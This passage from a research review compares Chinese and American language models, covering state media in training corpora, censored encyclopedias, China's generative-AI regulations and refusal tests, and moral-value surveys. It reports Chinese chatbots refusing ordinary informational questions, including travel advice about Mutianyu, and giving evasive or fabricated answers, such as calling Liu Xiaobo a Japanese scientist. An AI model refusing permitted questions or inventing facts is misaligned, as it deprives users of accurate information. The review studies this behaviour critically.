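The additional training also changed answers in other languages. The change was largest in languages whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, because the model represents the shared characters with the same tokens. English shares few tokens with Chinese, so English answers should change less. Qwen 2.5 does not fit this prediction very well, since its preference for China was strong even when Bladon and Bent asked in English.

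The design nearly reverses that of Bladon and Bent's matched pairs. Waight and colleagues kept the post-training data the same and changed the documents the model was trained on beforehand, so any systematic difference between their three versions must come from those documents. The difference remained after instruction training, which matters for the corpus explanation because a developer's later training could in principle erase whatever a model learned from the web. But this was a light test, because the instruction data were in English and had no particular connection to China. A company that cares how its chatbot talks about Beijing can write training examples on that subject.

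### Whether the effect would be as large in an ordinary corpus

Every document added in the scripted-news version of the experiment came from the state, whereas only about one in 61 documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX matches state media. The order of training may also matter, because each step changes the weights a little and later steps can undo earlier changes. Llama was trained on the scripted news after the rest of its pretraining, and only instruction training followed. In a normal pretraining run, developers mix such articles with everything else, and a vast amount of unrelated text follows them. The same 6,400 articles would probably have much less influence in such a run, and perhaps none that could be measured.

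Llama 2's answers were also unusually easy to change with further training. Waight and colleagues had a good reason to pick a model with little exposure to Chinese state media, since it made the comparison cleaner. But when a model's training data contains few Chinese-language accounts of Chinese politics, adding a few thousand can have a large effect. A model from Alibaba or Baidu has presumably been trained on far more Chinese text of every kind.

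There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. A developer that used the whole Chinese part of CulturaX would take in 3.1 million matching documents, over 480 times as many as the 6,400 that changed Llama's answers. For some leaders and institutions, nearly a quarter of the relevant documents would match. Some developers also add selected documents late, in mid-training. If a company included official Chinese news at that stage, the experiment would resemble its training fairly closely.

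These considerations point in opposite directions, and the experiment cannot show which outweighs the other. To measure the effect in realistic conditions, researchers would have to pretrain two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in whether they include the state-coordinated documents, which would be much more expensive than further training on 64,000 documents. The experiment does show that a modest amount of state-scripted text can change a model's answers about the government that scripted it.

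### What censorship removes

Searching for copies of official articles cannot detect the text that censorship has kept off the web. Two members of the same team, Yang and Roberts, had earlier studied this loss more directly. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), they compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a similar encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu.

Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, and its editors must register under their real names. Pages on national leaders, politics and the military may cite only government media, such as *Xinhua* and *People's Daily*. Many subjects have no page, including the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests) and the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on Wu'erkaixi, a leader of those protests, the site returned an error.

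Chinese Wikipedia has no such review, but censorship has affected it too. China has blocked the whole Chinese edition since May 2015, and the site lost around 3 million page views a day as a result. An earlier block, in 2005, reduced contributions even from people outside mainland China, who could still edit but had fewer readers. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size makes it attractive as training data. The state therefore restricted what Baidu Baike could contain and also left every developer in the world with a smaller Chinese Wikipedia to train on.

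The study predates chatbots and uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Other researchers had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. Yang and Roberts measured whether a political word *t*, such as "election", was closer to a set *A* of positive words or a set *B* of negative ones:

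*s*(*t*) = mean of cos(*t*, *p*) over *p* in *A* − mean of cos(*t*, *q*) over *q* in *B*,

where the cosine is higher when two words are more alike in use. In an invented example, if "election" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative ones, its score is +0.10. For each category of political words, they subtracted the average score in Wikipedia from the average in Baidu Baike and divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

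They used two pairs of positive and negative word sets. The first pair came from themes in Chinese propaganda, with positive words for stability and prosperity and negative words for chaos and decline. The second came from a general Chinese dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words. In the table, a negative number means that Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia, and a dagger marks p ≤ 0.05 in a one-sided test of the predicted direction.

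| Category | Effect with propaganda themes | Effect with general dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom | −0.62† | +0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50† | −0.56† |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33† |
| Collective action | −0.66† | −0.09 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91† | +0.50 |
| Social control | +0.70† | +0.68† |
| Surveillance | +0.09 | +0.73† |
| The Communist Party | +1.05† | +1.39† |
| Historical events | +0.14 | +0.27† |
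| People the party praises | +0.59† | +1.17† |

Eighteen of the twenty effects have the sign Yang and Roberts predicted. The difference is clearest for the party and the people it praises. When they repeated the comparison with *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, in place of Baidu Baike, most effects were similar in size, so on these subjects the encyclopedia resembled the party press. Baidu Baike links freedom and collective action with chaos and decline more than Wikipedia does, but the general dictionary shows no clear difference for either.

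The row for people the party denounces is odd because the two effects have opposite signs. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for the embeddings to show strong associations. They counted links to pages about 18 of them and found that Wikipedia had more links for two thirds, although it is much smaller than Baidu Baike. If this explanation is right, censorship limits a model's information about dissidents more than it gives the model negative associations with them. That would be consistent with Pan and Xu's study, in which a Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

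The method may also understate what is missing from a corpus, because a word has an embedding only if it occurs there. Yang and Roberts had to drop six political words that one of the encyclopedias lacked, and a name that censors had removed completely could not appear in the comparison.

To see whether the difference had practical consequences, they trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines with each set of embeddings. Accuracy was similar (82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of program), but the programs made different mistakes. One headline quoted Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A program trained with Baidu Baike embeddings classified it as negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers classified it as positive.

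This bias was smaller in better programs. For headlines about freedom, the estimated difference between the Baidu Baike and Wikipedia versions was −0.13 with the simplest method, −0.06 with the next and −0.04 with the most accurate. For elections, it fell from −0.11 to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A more capable program probably relies less on the associations of single words and more on the whole headline. Large language models do this far better than any program from 2021, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. But the difference for people the party praises stayed at 0.06 with all three methods.

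Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Censorship also influences who becomes an editor and what those editors know, so nobody can observe what Baidu Baike would have looked like without it. Yang and Roberts treat Chinese Wikipedia as the closest available approximation, but it is imperfect. The mainland blocks the site, so many of its editors will come from elsewhere, and they may write differently about democracy for reasons unrelated to censorship.

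### From a shared web to a national gap

Most of this evidence concerns influences that reach every developer. The memorisation test found state-media phrases in American models, and the continued pretraining experiment also used one. If all companies trained on the same web in the same way, Chinese state media would affect Chinese and American models alike. The corpus can produce a national difference only if developers in different countries train on different text.

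Two companies' training corpora could differ politically just because the companies use languages in different proportions. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese text makes up 40% of one company's corpus and 5% of another's, and that both take it from CulturaX. State-coordinated documents would then make up about 0.66% of the first corpus and 0.08% of the second, an eightfold difference, even though neither company selected text for its politics. The first corpus might also contain less English text about China to balance the Chinese text.

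The choice of sources could widen the gap. A Chinese company has a reason to use Baidu Baike, which is larger than Chinese Wikipedia and covers more of what the company's customers ask about. An American company building a mainly English product has less need for it. But companies rarely publish what is in their training data, so it is unclear how much Chinese and American corpora differ in this respect.

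In Bladon and Bent's study, the Chinese base models did not favour China more than the Western ones did. This is evidence against the corpus explanation for judgements about conflicts between countries. It is weaker evidence about the questions that Waight and colleagues asked, which concerned China's leaders and political system. However, every model that Waight and colleagues compared had already been through instruction training, so they did not show their effect in a base model. A more direct test would give a Chinese and an American base model identical post-training and then ask both, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy.

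## The case that regulation produces the differences

Chinese law restricts what a public chatbot may write, so Chinese developers cannot freely choose their training text and training answers. If the law is a major cause of national differences, they should be largest on the subjects it restricts, and Chinese models released after the rules took effect should behave differently from earlier ones. Pan and Xu looked for both patterns in four Chinese and five American models.

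### What the rules ask of a developer

The central regulation is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven agencies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued it in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to that public.

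Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. Developers must also prevent discrimination, including by nationality. The article doesn't list forbidden topics, so each company must work out what would violate it.

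Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources and to take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the stricter draft of April 2023 would have made developers *ensure* those qualities in all training data and all outputs, a standard they call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the regulator softened the text.

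Other duties concern post-training. Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label training data, spot checks of their work, and training in legal compliance. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop and remove it, report to the authorities, and correct the model through measures such as further training, so an error in one conversation can lead to a change in the model's weights.

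A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator (Article 17). Inspectors may ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

The Measures contain no numerical thresholds. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, now supplies them. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.AI helped draft the standard. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, describes the standard as recommended, not mandatory.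 But one of the standard's stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would presumably find approval harder to get.

The standard requires developers to sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category includes political violations, discrimination, and infringements of copyright and privacy. A source can be a whole web domain or a whole open dataset. If a developer samples 1,000 pages from a foreign news site and 60 contain banned political content, it must drop the whole site, including the other 940 pages. This rule could remove far more text than a filter that checks one document at a time. Developers must also filter what they collect. In the final check, people must review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images,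 and at least 96% must be acceptable.

CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft of a companion standard on training data, has an introduction explaining that safety here includes the censorship of text that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

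For post-training, the national standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples, and at least one reviewer must approve each example. The developer then tests the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. This test applies to the model's original output, before any other software has processed it. A company therefore has to change the model's weights to pass, rather than put a strict filter in front of a model that answers freely.

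A separate test covers refusals. The developer keeps one list of questions that the model must refuse and another that it must answer, and samples at least 300 from each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The second list must include questions about China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refused every question about China would fail the test.

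The serving rules require companies to detect banned content in users' messages with keyword lists or classifiers, use human monitors, and suspend service for users who keep sending such content. The standard's suggested methods include a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates every week.

CSET, which also translated this standard, doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

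### How the regulator enforces them

Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams audited models for compliance, focusing heavily on whether the models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. By January 2026 Beijing had more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total according to the city government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). This implies about 670 or more nationwide.

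Singer and Sheehan also suggest that the regulator may tolerate occasional lapses because a chatbot gives each answer to one person, while a post on social media can reach millions.

The 2025 campaign in which Baichuan dropped questionable data sources focused mainly on misuse such as deepfakes, according to Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025). The three-month campaign began on 30 April (Wininger, *China Launches Special Campaign*). TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the targets in Shanghai included unregistered AI services as well as tools that undress people in photographs. The regulator there also found several platforms that had skipped the mandatory assessments, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. So some companies had been offering services without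 going through the process at all, two years after the Measures took effect.

The regulator has since paid more attention to training data. A four-month campaign that began on 30 April 2026 covers registration, safety reviews and the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The CAC announced the first results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved.

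Most of the Chinese base models that Bladon and Bent found to be roughly neutral came out in 2023 or 2024, before the national standard took effect and before either campaign, so they provide limited evidence about the effects of those measures. The technical document of February 2024 may already have influenced the later models. If the regulator now enforces its corpus rules seriously, newer base models could differ from these.

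### What nine models did with 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023 as requests for basic information, in the form "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". The subjects came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and pages of Chinese Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. The models answered all the questions in 100 separate conversations, in random order each time, though the researchers could not collect that many from Ernie Bot at every setting.

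The table gives the results for Chinese prompts, averaged where Pan and Xu tried several settings. Lengths are in characters and exclude refusals.

| Model | Refusal rate | Completely inaccurate | Length, all questions | Length, 30 less-sensitive questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% | 406 | 591 |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | 18% | 247 | 322 |
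| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 9% | 447 | 457 |
| Llama 2 uncensored (2023) | 2.8% | not measured | 328 | 331 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2% | 10% | 382–390 | 413–416 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1.3% | not measured | 318 | 322 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0% | 7% | 516 | 546 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 0% | 8% | 982 | 1,114 |

The gap in refusal rates is large, and even ChatGLM's 10% is clearly above the American models' rates. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, because Pan and Xu identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short replies. By this measure, the "uncensored" version of Llama 2 refused more often than the ordinary one.

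BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then protests and associations. The order was similar for other Chinese models, with small variations. The Chinese models refused very few questions about national leaders, policies or historical events.

The evidence on answer length is weaker than it appears from the averages. Pan and Xu report that the Chinese models wrote shorter answers even after they excluded refusals. Based on the table, the Chinese models average about 360 characters and the American ones about 505, but GPT-4o accounts for most of that gap. Without it, the American average is about 390, and ChatGLM wrote longer answers than GPT-4.

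BaiChuan, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek gave answers that were 20% to 31% shorter on the full question set than on the 30 less-sensitive questions, while the other six models' answers were 1% to 12% shorter. So even when the three Chinese models released under the Measures did answer questions on sensitive subjects, they shortened their answers.

The Chinese models differed in accuracy. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot had much higher rates of completely inaccurate answers than the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-3.5, and both had slightly lower rates than GPT-4. But BaiChuan's rate may understate its inaccuracy, because it refused to answer 60% of the questions. If the rate is a share of all 145 questions, about a fifth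 of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate.

Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the central fact. An answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, but never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The description of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist is a fabrication.

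The three kinds probably have different causes. The model seems to have learned its reply about Wei Jingsheng from cautious training answers. Its answer about censorship could come from such answers too, or from state media in the corpus. Fabrication is harder to attribute directly to the law, because the Measures ban false information and a model that knows little about a dissident may guess. Pan and Xu accept that both filtering and sparse knowledge can produce completely inaccurate answers.

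### The argument by elimination

Pan and Xu argue for regulation as the cause by ruling out the alternatives. They did not observe any company responding to the law. Chinese developers may have less money, computing power or expertise, their customers may want different things, and their training text differs. Pan and Xu reason that if one of these were the main cause, Chinese models should also refuse unusually often to answer questions on subjects that censors mostly leave alone.

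They marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive, including ones about Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, China's law against domestic violence and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese government permits discussion of these subjects or publicises its own account of them. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and the gap with the American models was much smaller.

DeepSeek wrote longer answers to these 30 questions than every American model except GPT-4o. This is good evidence that its short answers elsewhere were not due to poor Chinese, a small budget or some other general lack of ability.

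The test is less convincing against the market explanation. Businesses that buy a chatbot may want it to avoid controversial subjects, and they would worry more about Falun Gong than about the domestic violence law. Regulation also partly determines who a Chinese company's customers are, which makes it hard to treat regulation and the market as rival explanations. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Article 20 of the Measures provides for technical measures against foreign services that do not comply.

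The test is even weaker as evidence against the corpus explanation. Censorship has removed the most text about the subjects on which the models refuse most, so a lack of training text would produce the same pattern. Pan and Xu's choice of the 30 questions makes this problem worse. They first used their own judgement and then checked that information about each subject was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, so in effect they picked subjects that the censored web covers well. Their list of refusal phrases also includes "I do not know", so a model that honestly admitted ignorance would count as refusing.

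Pan and Xu also argue against the corpus explanation on the grounds that switching the prompt from Chinese to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese to an American model. Some refusals are also hard to explain by ignorance alone. BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements more often than questions about protests. The first group includes the 1989 Tiananmen protests, one of the most widely documented events in recent Chinese history, while the second includes little-known local incidents such as a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. Both groups mix famous and obscure subjects, though, so a better test would compare refusals with the amount of text that exists about each subject. Pan and Xu also mention that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, and suspect that the reason was nearby rock inscriptions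 praising Mao. A shortage of information can hardly explain that refusal, but it is a single anecdote.

### The model released before the rules

The ChatGLM version in the study came out before 15 August 2023 and refused least of the four Chinese models. Excluding refusals, it also wrote the longest answers in the full set. The American models changed little between the two periods, so a worldwide trend towards more refusals is unlikely.

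But one model is very little evidence. If the Measures had no effect and the four Chinese models differed only by chance, the earliest would still have the lowest refusal rate one time in four. ChatGLM's rate is 22 points below Ernie Bot's, a gap that Pan and Xu want to attribute to the Measures. However, Ernie Bot and BaiChuan both came out after the Measures took effect, and Ernie Bot's rate is 28 points below BaiChuan's, so companies under the same rules evidently differ by more than that gap.

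Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM also has academic origins, and a university group may care less about political risk than Baidu does. They write that the pattern is suggestive but does not identify a causal effect.

The date is also an imprecise dividing line, because companies could read the draft in April 2023 and China already had rules on online content and algorithms. Singer and Sheehan note that Baidu released a limited, invite-only version of Ernie Bot a month before the draft appeared. A company that had spent years removing posts from its other products would probably have restricted a chatbot before a chatbot law required it. A stronger comparison would use several versions of the same company's model, some from before April 2023 and some from after August, but few Chinese chatbots are old enough.

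### Which step produced the refusals

All nine models that Pan and Xu tested had been through post-training, so BaiChuan's 60% could reflect training examples that taught it to decline, or a corpus with little about dissidents. A hosted model's refusals could also come from a serving filter, since the researchers saw only the text that the companies' programming interfaces returned.

Knowing which of the three steps produced the differences would not settle the law's role, since the rules cover all three. Baichuan's change of data sources doesn't help settle it, because the change came two years after the model that Pan and Xu tested.

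Pan and Xu state that their study "does not establish a causal linkage between regulatory pressures and censorship behaviors" in Chinese models. They conclude that regulation "may be an important factor". However, they define censorship as restriction that companies carry out under government compulsion, so calling a refusal censorship already assumes that the government compelled it.

### Values other than refusal

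The legal explanation is most plausible for refusals, because the rules govern which content a service may produce. They contain no guidance on divorce or euthanasia, so they are little reason to expect Chinese and American models to differ on the moral surveys that Haslett and colleagues used.

It is less clear whether regulation explains country favourability. A company that trains a model to answer questions about China and its history without harming the country's image might also make the model favour China in other situations. This could explain Qwen's strong preference for China in Bladon and Bent's stories. But the Measures do not require a model to side with China over Japan when a military aircraft strays across a border, and the rules against discrimination by nationality arguably discourage it. Yi leaned slightly against China, although its developer, 01.AI, operates under the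 same law as Qwen's developer, Alibaba.

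## The case that models from different countries mostly share the same values

Chinese and American models seem to give similar answers to questions that have little to do with Chinese law, such as whether divorce is acceptable. If so, national differences may be limited to a fairly narrow set of political subjects. The main evidence comes from Haslett and colleagues, who gave two moral surveys to ten models from each country and found that all twenty resembled American respondents more than Chinese ones.

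### Comparing a model with a person

Each model answered each survey 20 times, and the researchers averaged its ratings for each item. They compared these averages with the individual answers of 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey.

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, which would make two lenient respondents look alike even if they disagreed about what matters. The researchers therefore standardised the ratings, subtracting each respondent's average from every answer and dividing by the standard deviation. They then calculated the cosine similarity between a model's standardised ratings *u* and a person's *v*:

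cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ *u*ᵢ² × √Σ *v*ᵢ²).

The result is 1 if the two have the same pattern of ratings, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For standardised ratings it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient.

Here is an invented example with three items, rated from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Corporal punishment | Similarity to the model |
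| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 8 | 5 | 2 | |
| American respondent | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Chinese respondent | 4 | 2 | 6 | −0.50 |

The model's average is 5, so subtracting it turns the model's ratings into +3, 0 and −3. The American's ratings become +2, +1 and −3 in the same way. Multiplying item by item and adding gives 6 + 0 + 9 = 15, and dividing by √18 × √14 gives 0.94. Dividing by the standard deviations first would not change the result. An American who answered 9, 8 and 4, two points higher on every item, would also score 0.94.

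### What the surveys found

On the World Values Survey, the models' average similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. The developer's country changed this gap by only 0.03, from roughly 0.315 for American models to 0.285 for Chinese ones, so Chinese models were also closer on average to American respondents than to Chinese respondents. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the developer's country had no detectable effect on the gap (p > 0.7).

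The researchers compared Chinese respondents' answers with those the models gave in Chinese, and American respondents' answers with those the models gave in English, so the result isn't an artefact of asking only in English.

The 0.03 is statistically significant, but I wouldn't read much into it. The regression uses every pairing of a model with a respondent, up to about 77,000 of them, but includes only fifteen models (eight Chinese and seven American) because the other five refused some items. A different choice of models could easily change the result. The gap of 0.30 is much less likely to depend on that choice, since the models share it.

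The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a weaker test because it barely separates the two populations. The average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. Haslett and colleagues checked whether this could explain their finding, and each of the twenty models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey is still more convincing, because its Chinese average matches Chinese individuals better than Americans.

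The models are also "American" only relative to the one other population in the study. The study doesn't show whether they would be closer still to Swedes or Canadians.

### The items behind the gap

To find out which questions mattered, the researchers removed some and measured how the gap changed. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, they removed one moral dimension at a time. Removing Care, which concerns avoiding physical and emotional harm to others, was the only change that brought the models closer to Chinese respondents relative to American ones. The models and the Americans rated Care statements highest, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Chinese and American models did not differ on this.

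But removing Care only reduced the gap from 0.175 to 0.119, so about two thirds of it remained. Removing Authority or Loyalty made the gap larger, so the models were not especially American on these dimensions.

On the World Values Survey, where the gap in this analysis was 0.278, the researchers removed single items.

| Action | Respondents who find it more justifiable | Reduction in the gap without this item |
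| --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexuality | American | 0.028 |
| Corporal punishment | Chinese | 0.025 |
| Casual sex | American | 0.019 |
| Taking government benefits illicitly | Chinese | 0.018 |
| Abortion | American | 0.008 |
| Divorce | American | 0.007 |

No single item accounts for more than about a tenth of the gap. The developer's country mattered only on the homosexuality item, where the Chinese models unexpectedly rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

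Haslett and colleagues also gave every model the surveys in both languages, and with a Chinese persona, an American persona or no stated nationality. They report that a Chinese prompt or persona reduced the American lean only slightly. Their regression coefficients imply that switching from English to Chinese and switching from an American to a Chinese persona each narrowed the World Values Survey gap by about 0.08. If the average gap was still around 0.30, it would be 0.38 for an English survey with an American persona and 0.22 for a Chinese survey with a Chinese persona. I would call that difference more than slight, and it is several times the effect of the developer's country. But even with a Chinese survey and persona, the average model remained clearly closer to Americans.

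### Other tests of general values

A survey written for humans may not suit language models, because it can include questions about things they don't do, such as disciplining children. In *Divergence or Fusion?*, a workshop poster at the AAAI 2026 conference, Ma, Tong and colleagues instead used a list of values intended for AI systems. They had 11 Chinese and 9 American models rank 25 values, five in each of five groups: practical (such as efficiency), epistemic (accuracy), protective (preventing harm), social (empathy) and personal (emotional expression). A model's score for a group is the average rank of its five values, so a model that ranked the protective values first through fifth would score 3 for that group.

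The models generally ranked protective and epistemic values high and personal values low. Chinese and American models did not differ significantly on any of the five groups of values. Ma and colleagues also sorted the models by how similar their rankings were. This produced four clusters, which they call social–ethical, rational–instrumental, balanced–general and warm–caring, and each contained both Chinese and American models. They conclude that training and alignment choices shape a model's values, rather than its country of origin.

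The mixed clusters are good evidence that nationality is not the main difference between these models, but weak evidence about the cause, because the poster compares finished models without varying their training. With only twenty models, a moderate national difference could also exist without reaching statistical significance. A ranking that puts accuracy above pleasure may mostly reflect that every company wants to sell a reliable assistant.

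Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek a 40-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. All three gave high priority to benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone else). They could still differ on other values, though, and one Chinese model cannot represent all Chinese models.

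Haslett and colleagues describe an earlier study by Xuelin Liu and others (2024), which reported that GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values while ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. That study covered only two models from each country, and its only human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students, used as a stand-in for Western people. The newer study has much better human data, but it also used newer models, so both results could be right.

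### Why Chinese models might answer like Americans

Haslett and colleagues propose three causes but tested none of them. They call the causes speculation because neither American nor Chinese companies disclose enough about their training.

Models from different countries may share values partly because they train on so much English text. About half the text on the web is in English, according to Common Crawl figures, and a developer who needs as much text as possible will use a lot of it. A Chinese base model could then learn English speakers' attitudes to divorce along with their language. In any language, the people who write online also differ from the country's population as a whole. If Chinese web users are younger and more urban than the people who answered the World Values Survey, even a corpus entirely in Chinese would not reproduce the survey's averages.

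Companies may also train for harmlessness in similar ways. Developers commonly aim for a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant, and because harm is the opposite of Care, this training could raise a model's Care ratings whatever the developer's country. The training explains models' World Values Survey answers less well, because it leads to disapproval of corporal punishment only if the trainers count corporal punishment as harm, and people disagree about whether it is. Chinese regulation may add to the similarity, since its rules on discrimination and obscene or violent content overlap with what American companies restrict by choice.

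The third proposed cause is that Chinese developers trained on the output of American models. A company might copy deliberately, by distilling a rival's model to get good performance cheaply, or without intending to, by using a public dataset of chatbot conversations or collecting web pages that contain chatbot answers.

Distillation could plausibly pass values from one model to another, since the student models in Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments acquired their teachers' preferences. The evidence that this happened in the commercial models is much weaker. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on data distilled from its GPT models, but OpenAI is a competitor. Users have also seen DeepSeek introduce itself as GPT-4, but this could happen to any model trained on enough copied ChatGPT conversations. Those conversations could also transmit values.

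If distillation is the explanation, a student model should resemble its particular teacher and not just Americans in general, which is a more specific prediction than the other two explanations make. An anonymous web post, *AI Worldviews*, says *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models and placed them on a chart with two axes, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. By that account, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, as expected if R1 was distilled from GPT. But DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. The account is secondhand, and two models can be close on a chart by coincidence, but it suggests that a resemblance to an American model need not last from one release to the next.

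Haslett and colleagues point out that distillation also cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not explain why the American teacher model answers like Americans. DeepSeek refused far more of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics than GPT-4o did, so if DeepSeek did learn from GPT, something else in its training or its filters overrode GPT's behaviour on those subjects.

### Models on political figures

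*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), a study by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, has a title that seems to contradict all this. Dolan (2026) describes the study for the psychology news site PsyPost in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

The researchers tested 19 models from the United States, China, Europe and the United Arab Emirates on 3,991 political figures born after 1850, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They asked a model to describe a person, without mentioning politics or asking for an opinion. They then had the same model rate, on a five-point scale, how positively its description portrayed the person. Tags from the Manifesto Project, a scheme for coding party programmes, linked each figure to themes such as human rights or market regulation. A model that tends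 to describe people with the human rights tag more positively than others would count as favouring human rights.

Western models were generally more positive about figures associated with human rights, inclusivity and civic-mindedness. Chinese models were more positive about figures associated with state stability, economic control and support for China, and more critical of people China regards as dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured free-market figures.

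Models from different companies in the same country also differed. According to Dolan, Google's Gemini favoured progressive and environmentalist figures, while Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. Alibaba's Qwen had a more international outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. De Bie, one of the researchers, said that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter because so many people use the models.

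Asking for a plain description is closer to ordinary use than a survey is, but it mixes a model's values with its knowledge. If a Chinese model has little information about a dissident beyond a criminal conviction, it will write an unflattering description whether or not its values oppose dissent. In the second step, each model also grades its own text, and one model might rate "a controversial activist" as neutral while another rates it as negative.

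The results also depend on which people have each tag. Suppose Chinese models describe Chinese human rights activists coldly but treat all other activists as Western models do. Their average for human rights would still fall, which would look like a general difference in values. Only a general difference would also lower their scores for activists with no connection to China, such as a campaigner against apartheid.

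### Is it morals against politics?

The two findings may not conflict, because Haslett and colleagues asked about private conduct and moral principles, while Buyl and colleagues asked about political figures. Chinese and American models could agree about divorce but disagree about Liu Xiaobo. However, one study used ratings and the other used free text, so the difference in findings could come from either the topics or the methods.

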